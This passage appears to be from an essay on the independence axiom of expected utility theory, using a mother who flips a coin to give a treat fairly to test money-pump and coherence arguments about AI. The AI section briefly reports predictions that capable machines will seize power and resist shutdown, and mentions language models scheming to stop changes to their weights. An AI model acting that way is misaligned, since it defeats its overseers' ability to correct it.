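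The theory replaces the independence axiom with an averaging axiom, which ranks "A or B" between A and B, or level with them if they are equally good. Broome stresses that averaging is much weaker than independence, because it applies only with the probabilities that A and B already have. A further axiom, impartiality, concerns a test for whether two equally good propositions are equally probable. The agent joins each of them, using "or", to the same third proposition, one that is better or worse than they are, and checks whether the results are equally good. Impartiality requires the test to give the same answer whichever third proposition the agent uses.

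With fewer comparisons, an agent's preferences no longer fix her probabilities, and they fix her utilities less tightly. Suppose that a piece of good news has utility 1 and a piece of bad news −1, that each has probability ½, and that nothing is better than the good news or worse than the bad. Broome's formulas give another description of the same preferences, with probabilities of ¾ and ¼ and utilities of ⅔ and −2. The average utility is zero in both descriptions, and both give the same rankings. The preferences fix the probabilities only if utilities have no upper or lower bound.

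Whether the mother thinks her coin is fair does not depend on which description is used, because the permitted changes multiply the probabilities of equally good propositions by the same factor. She thinks Abby's winning and Ben's winning equally good, so if they are equally probable in one description, they are equally probable in all.

Other problems are harder to avoid. Preferences among arbitrary propositions are difficult to infer from choices. Critics object that the theory confuses evidence with causes, since it can recommend an act merely because the act would be good news. Broome answered that this objection counts against it as a theory of decision but not as a theory of what is better. In this setting, Harsanyi's theorem also needs much stronger assumptions, including that everyone's utilities are unbounded above and below.

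### What might have happened to Ben

Jeffrey's theory can also help explain why a flip matters. In *Counterfactual Desirability*, Stefánsson and Bradley (2017) extend it to propositions about what would have happened, and argue that these often affect the value of what does happen. If Abby wins the flip, she gets the treat and Ben would have got it had the coin landed the other way. If her mother simply gives it to her, she gets the treat and would have got it however a coin had landed. The mother can value the first combination at 10.1 and the second at 10 and still maximize desirability, Jeffrey's word for utility.

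The proposal also covers Allais's gambler, who finds it worse to end up with nothing if she could have had a million for certain. Anyone who defends the axiom while describing outcomes in the ordinary way has to explain why regret and fairness should not matter.

But a choice is not fair merely because the other child could have got the treat. A mother might give it to whichever child she feels fonder of that morning. Ben would have got it if her mood had been different, but that is unlikely to console him. It also matters how likely the other outcome was and what it depended on. Accounting for this requires something like Bradley and Stefánsson's other explanation, on which the chances themselves have value, or Broome's theory of claims.

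### Models without independence

Several economists have kept the original outcomes and dropped the axiom, for a practical reason. Economists usually attach utility to goods that an observer can see and count, which helps them derive predictions such as the law of demand. They could derive far fewer predictions from a model that allowed any feature of a procedure to affect utility.

Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal (1992) looked for a version of Harsanyi's theorem that allows for ex ante fairness. They kept his assumptions that individuals maximize expected utility and that the social ranking respects unanimity. They replaced independence for society with a symmetry condition, under which, for example, mixing two equally good lotteries nine to one is as good as mixing them one to nine. They also assumed that society prefers to randomize between equally good options when people disagree about which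 is better. They proved that social welfare is then a quadratic function of individual utilities that favours balance between them.

A simple example is W = a + b + ab, where a and b are Abby's and Ben's expected utilities, on a scale where getting the treat is 1 and going without is 0. If exactly one child gets the treat and Abby's chance is p, then W = 1 + p(1 − p), which is the rule that already fitted the mother's preferences.

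Dropping independence raises a question about beliefs, because theorists usually infer a person's probabilities from her bets. They rely on monotonicity, the principle that improving an outcome in some event improves the whole option, and that swapping in an equally good outcome changes nothing. The mother violates the second part, which amounts to State Dominance. Grant proved that an agent can violate both independence and monotonicity and still have ordinary subjective probabilities, so the mother's taste for fairness need not make her beliefs incoherent. If she has no coin and lets tomorrow's weather decide, she will like the plan best when she thinks rain has an even chance.

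Drew Fudenberg and David Levine (2012) asked how to extend models of fairness from riskless outcomes to risky ones, and showed that both obvious methods have drawbacks. The first method is to judge how fair each final result is and take the expected value. This satisfies independence but cannot account for ex ante fairness. The second is to work out what each person can expect and judge the fairness of those expectations. This can account for the mother's preference, but it violates independence and ignores ex post fairness.

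Kota Saito (2013) combined the two methods, putting a weight of δ on equality in what people can expect and 1 − δ on equality in what they end up with. He gave conditions on an agent's choices that lead to this form. His model concerns people who divide money between themselves and others, but the idea also applies to the mother. If the gap between the children counts as a loss, an outright gift leaves a gap of 1 both in their chances and in the result, so the loss is 1. A fair flip removes the gap in chances but leaves the one in the result, so the loss is 1 − δ. She therefore prefers the flip if she gives any weight to chances.

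The same parameter, δ, determines the choice in Adler and Sanchirico's example, where one policy gives two people 3 and 1 for certain and the other flips a coin to decide who gets 4 and who gets 0. The certain policy has a loss of 2 and the coin flip has a loss of 4(1 − δ), so an agent prefers the coin flip only if δ is above one half.

These models restrict the mother's preferences more than Broome's description does. In Epstein and Segal's model, for example, she must like a coin that favours Abby nine times in ten exactly as much as one that favours Ben nine times in ten. Under Broome's finer description, she could like one and hate the other without breaking any axiom, unless some further view about fairness ruled it out. A model that drops independence is therefore more useful for predicting her choices than one that keeps it but sets no limit on how finely outcomes can be described.

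The models have drawbacks too. By Hammond's theorem, a mother who follows them must let past risks affect her choices, revise her plans, or stop judging plans by their lotteries. She also has to reject monotonicity, which many people find harder to give up than independence. Broome's mother avoids these problems. When she refuses Ben a second flip, she can say that if she hands over the treat, the outcome will include Abby's having won it fairly. But whether she needed that defence or simply liked flipping coins depends on what she owed Ben, which the axioms don't determine.

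## What the example does to coherence arguments, 2010 to 2026

For most of the past two decades, writers on artificial intelligence have used the axioms of expected utility to predict what very capable machines will do. In what is called a coherence argument, they reason that anyone whose choices break the axioms can be exploited, and that a very capable machine will not let others exploit it. They conclude that such a machine will satisfy the axioms and act as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defended the link between these arguments and "goal-directed" AI, which consistently does whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. Many writers also predict that such a machine will gather power and resources and resist attempts to shut it down.

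If the argument works on the usual description of outcomes, no very capable machine will share the mother's preference. A very capable machine with one treat to give and no preference between the children would not pay even a penny to let a fair coin decide.

### A money pump for independence

A money pump is a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave her certain to be worse off. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) sets a strict test, under which the agent must pay for something she could have kept for free, even though she knew in advance what offers she would face. Without that knowledge, she might lose only because the exploiter knows more than she does, which would not show that her preferences are irrational.

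His money pump for the independence axiom works on the agent in Hammond's argument, who prefers L to M but prefers a coin flip between M and N to a coin flip between L and N.

1. She holds the flip between M and N, which gives her M on heads and N on tails.
2. Before the toss, an exploiter offers her the same flip with a small fee taken off both results. If she accepts, there are no more offers.
3. If she refuses and the coin lands heads, the exploiter will offer to swap M for L at no charge. She prefers L, so she would accept.
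4. She foresees this. Refusing the first offer therefore amounts to holding the flip between L and N, which she likes less than the flip between M and N with the fee taken off.
5. She pays the fee. If she had refused both offers, she would have kept the flip between M and N for nothing.

This pump works on a mother who judges afresh after each flip. Suppose a neighbour offers to toss the coin and hand over the treat at once, for a fee of 0.03 on the V scale. If the mother tosses the coin herself, Ben will ask for another flip whenever Abby wins, and she will agree. Her own toss is worth 1.1875, while the neighbour's is worth 1.25 − 0.03 = 1.22. She hires the neighbour, although she could have had the same fair chances for free by tossing the coin and ignoring Ben. She would accept any fee below 0.0625.

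The mother does much worse if she doesn't look ahead. Suppose each flip costs 0.1. After every flip, she compares handing over the treat, worth 1, with flipping again, worth 1.25 − 0.1 = 1.15, so she keeps paying to flip and never hands it over. By the third flip she has spent 0.3, more than the extra 0.25 that a fair flip is worth to her over an outright gift.

Foresight helps only a little. If she can flip at most twice, she foresees that she will use both flips. Flipping twice is worth 1.05 after the payments, still more than an outright gift, so she pays twice for the equal chances that one flip would have given. If she can flip up to three times, she foresees paying three times and ending up with 0.95, so she gives the treat away without flipping. A mother who keeps to the first result pays 0.1 once and gets 1.15.

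Gustafsson lists what his argument assumes:

- The agent looks ahead, and trusts herself to choose rationally at any later point she can reach without having made a mistake.
- A rational agent who knows the set-up never pays an exploiter for what she could have kept by walking away.
- If she prefers one thing to another, she would still prefer it after giving up some small amount.
- The series of offers is possible, and preferences that would force her to act irrationally in one possible situation are irrational in every situation.
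- Her choice at each point depends only on what she can still reach from there. He calls this Decision-Tree Separability, and it plays the part of decision-tree consequentialism.

Machina's mother is indifferent between the two gifts, and Gustafsson needs further assumptions to handle indifference, including that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. The neighbour's offer doesn't depend on these assumptions. It works on any mother who prefers another flip to handing over the treat and prefers a fair coin to one that favours Ben three to one.

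### Keeping to the first result

The argument against the mother depends on the last assumption, because if she may count the chance Ben has already had, she ignores his request and does not need the neighbour. Gustafsson therefore spends a chapter arguing that she may not keep to a plan merely because she made it.

If she would now rather flip again but hands Abby the treat anyway, she acts against her own preference, which should already reflect everything she cares about. She can say that the plan served her well at the start. Gustafsson replies that the alternative then was to have no plan, while the alternative now is a second flip, which she prefers. She might instead change her preferences when she adopts the plan, so that she no longer wants a second flip. Gustafsson thinks this concedes the point, since she had to give up her original preferences to escape the pump. Nor does he think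 she should care, for its own sake, about having kept to a plan or avoided a pump. He regards an opportunity she has already lost as a sunk cost.

A resolute chooser can avoid losing money by ranking complete plans and carrying out the best one. She never pays a fee for a plan she could have had without it, because she ranks the plan without the fee higher. This protection requires her to know what offers are coming and to rank plans consistently, but her ranking need not satisfy independence.

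That answer is enough for predicting what machines will do, though it may not satisfy a philosopher who wants to know what is rational. Gustafsson says that he is defending money-pump arguments, not money pumps as a way of making money, and he counts it as a success for the argument if people change their preferences to avoid being exploited. But a coherence argument relies on the threat of actual loss, and a machine built to keep to its plans does not suffer that loss, even if its reasons halfway through a plan look odd to a philosopher.

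Gustafsson does not think the mother is irrational, either. In a footnote on Machina's example, he explains her preference much as Broome does, by counting a fair win and an unfair one as different outcomes. Her preference then satisfies the independence axiom, so the money pump does not apply to her.

### Coarse outcomes or fine ones

The example poses a dilemma for the coherence argument. If we describe outcomes only by who gets the treat, the mother violates independence, but she need not be exploitable. If we also include how the child came to get it, she maximizes expected utility, but almost anyone does when outcomes are described in that much detail.

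When the mother pays 0.1 for a flip, she gets the equal chances she wanted for her children. A defender may object to the first half that she wastes the money, because whichever way the coin lands, one child has the treat, she does not mind which, and she is 0.1 poorer than if she had simply given it to Abby. This objection succeeds only if equal chances do not count as something she cares about, and avoiding exploitation gives no reason to exclude them.

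The mother differs from an expected utility maximizer who is indifferent between the children only in her willingness to pay for the coin flip. The maximizer may also flip a coin to break the tie if doing so is free. Seeing a machine toss a coin between two equal claimants is therefore very little evidence about whether it satisfies independence.

The other half of the dilemma is worse for prediction. The mother who pays 0.1 for every flip and never hands over the treat is also maximizing expected utility if her outcomes include the number of flips and she enjoys each flip more than she minds the fee. When outcomes are described this finely, nobody can distinguish an agent who is losing money from one who is buying something she likes.

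The obvious repair is to limit outcomes to states of the world that the agent cares about. If a machine cares only about who has the treat tomorrow, the coin flip is not part of the outcome, and the independence axiom rules out paying for one. We can make this prediction only if we know what the machine cares about. Assuming that machines will have simple goals does not exclude a concern for equal chances, which can also be simple, as the mother's bonus of p(1 − p) shows.

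### The debate on LessWrong

In 2010, a contributor writing as Academian posted *VNM expected utility theory* on LessWrong, a web forum where people discuss decision theory and AI safety. In this version of the example, a parent is indifferent whether a son or a daughter gets a free car, but may prefer a coin flip. Academian thought the most natural repair was to count "gets the car by a coin toss" as a separate outcome, but admitted that this undermines the von Neumann-Morgenstern (VNM) theorem.

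Academian preferred to reinterpret indifference to mean that the parent may like the coin flip better, but not enough to give up any chance of something that matters. If the possible outcomes include a death, this requires only that the parent refuse to risk a life for a fair coin flip. If the outcomes concern only who gets the car, it requires that the parent not prefer a lottery that gives each child a 49 per cent chance of the car, and a 2 per cent chance that neither gets it, to simply giving the car to one of them.

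Many people who favour a coin would probably accept that small risk. The rule W = a + b + ab, which fits the mother's preferences, values the lottery at 0.49 + 0.49 + 0.49² = 1.22 and an outright gift at 1. A parent who followed it would accept a risk of up to 17 per cent that neither child got the car. Academian's reading therefore defends the axiom only in the case of people who care very little about fairness. *On The Independence Axiom*, a LessWrong post of 2026, makes the same objection using a gambler who takes the risky option with ten million euros to fall back on, but not with five million.

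In 2022 Scott Garrabrant, who had worked on decision theory for AI, rejected the independence axiom outright. His example is a married couple, Alice and Bob. Alice would rather live in Atlanta and Bob in Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so they would choose Boston if those were the only options. But Bob has an 80 per cent chance of a job offer in California. He would like California far better than either city, and Alice likes it about as much as Boston. They agree to go to California if the offer comes and to Atlanta if it doesn't.

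The job offer doesn't come. Someone now proposes that Alice and Bob pay a penny to move to Boston instead, which they would have chosen if there had never been a job. They refuse because Bob would have done very well under the plan if the offer had come, so Alice should do well now that it hasn't. Garrabrant calls the couple updateless because they still give weight to what would have happened in California after learning that they can't go there.

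The mother refuses Ben in the same way. Bob's outcome is harder to accept, though, because he gets neither California nor Boston, and his only consolation is that he had a chance. Henning's remark about consoling hungry people with can openers also applies to him. In the plan's defense, it was a fair bargain when they made it.

Garrabrant goes further than McClennen, whose resolute agent keeps to a plan she has actually made. An updateless agent acts on the plan she would have made in advance, so the couple should choose Atlanta even if they never discussed what to do without the job. A mother who had not expected Ben to ask for a second flip could refuse on the grounds that she would have planned to.

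### Are there any coherence theorems?

Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) attacked the first step of the coherence argument, the claim that an agent must maximize expected utility or else choose something worse by its own standards. He found this claim in a 2007 paper by Steve Omohundro and in a long list of later writings, many of which cite theorems to support it. He argued that none of the theorems shows this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for instance, shows what follows from the axioms but is not about exploitation. Money-pump arguments are about exploitation, but they depend on assumptions that one can reject.

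The money pump argument for completeness relies on the assumption Machina rejects, that an agent's choices should not depend on options it has already turned down. An agent may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album, and still have none when someone adds a dollar to the egg. Its preferences then have a gap, because an indifferent agent would prefer the egg with the dollar. An agent with this gap might trade the egg and the dollar for the album, then trade the album for the egg alone, and end up a dollar poorer. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. The agent doesn't prefer the egg to the album, so this policy never requires it to act against its preferences.

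This doesn't directly help the mother, because her preferences are complete and the money pump that works against her when she judges afresh doesn't assume completeness. But Thornley's agent and the resolute mother avoid being pumped in a similar way, by letting something in the past affect what they choose.

A critic replied in the comments that such theorems do exist, and proved a small one. If an agent puts a price on every switch from one possible world to another, and nobody can profit by leading it through a loop of switches, then its preferences contain no cycle. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that ruling out cycles falls far short of establishing expected utility. Machina's mother is indifferent between the two gifts and prefers the flip to both, so her preferences contain no cycle, but they still violate independence. The critic agreed that coherence theorems alone cannot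 show that AI is dangerous, and that one must argue separately that it will have goals.

### Would a capable machine avoid exploitation?

The second step of the argument is also doubtful. Gustafsson is asking what is rational, so he needs only one possible situation in which an agent loses out. Predicting that a machine will not have certain preferences requires such situations to be likely and harmful. Somebody must know what the machine prefers, control the things it wants, and find it easier to set up a money pump than to lie to the machine. Companies face fierce competition, yet many of their boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences, and few companies seem to have failed for that reason. Removing every inconsistency also takes effort that designers could put into making a machine better informed.

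Competition will probably remove the exploitable behavior that causes the largest losses. The mother could avoid exploitation by no longer caring about equal chances or by sticking to the result of the first flip. The threat of exploitation gives no reason to expect her to stop caring about equal chances, and sticking to the result lets her keep a preference she values.

Anna Salamon, in *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options*, asks whether other kinds of mind might be just as stable as one that maximizes expected utility. Her tentative example is an economy. People who fear a flood spend money preparing for it, so if no flood comes they are poorer and their wishes count for less. Adding a chance of a flood therefore changes what the economy favours if no flood comes, which violates independence. Economies nevertheless grow more capable over time. Salamon says she has no mathematical account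 of how an economy protects itself against armies and thieves, but she also has none of how an expected utility maximizer keeps its parts under control. She also wonders whether language models that scheme to prevent changes to their weights do so because any clever mind would, or because they are imitating what people have written about AI.

In the comments on her post, Steven Byrnes suggests the plainer question of how much an agent cares about the future. Other things equal, an agent that cares only about the distant future will affect it more than one that also cares about, say, leaving humans in control. This is a better argument for expecting single-minded machines than the threat of money pumps, because it explains why agents that also care how things come about might lose influence. But it applies only where single-minded machines already exist and compete with others. Salamon adds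 that even a single-minded agent might do best by creating helpers with other aims, as someone interested in one branch of mathematics might employ researchers who love the whole subject.

*On The Independence Axiom* draws the most sweeping conclusion, that people should stop using expected utility to describe humans or AI. Its main argument is that a resolute chooser, an agent who keeps to its plans, is safe from exploitation even if its preferences violate independence. The post originally claimed that an agent who only foresees its later choices is also safe. Thornley pointed out that such an agent can still pay for something it could have had for free, as the mother does when she hires the neighbour, and the post now carries a correction.

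The argument shows that an agent can do without independence, but that is not yet a reason to give it up. The rest of the post's case relies largely on gamblers like Allais's, whose preferences are harder to defend than the mother's because no one else has a claim on the prize. The post's objection that fine-grained outcomes make the axiom "unfalsifiable" is more persuasive.

An agent that counts past chances must also decide how far back to count. The mother counts from just before the first flip. If she counted from before her children were born, she would include Harsanyi's great lottery of life, in which anyone might have turned out to be Abby, and she could give Abby the treat without flipping a coin. With either starting point, she can rank whole plans and keep to them, and no neighbour could make money from her. Knowing that a machine is safe from exploitation therefore wouldn't tell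 us whether it would flip the coin in her place.
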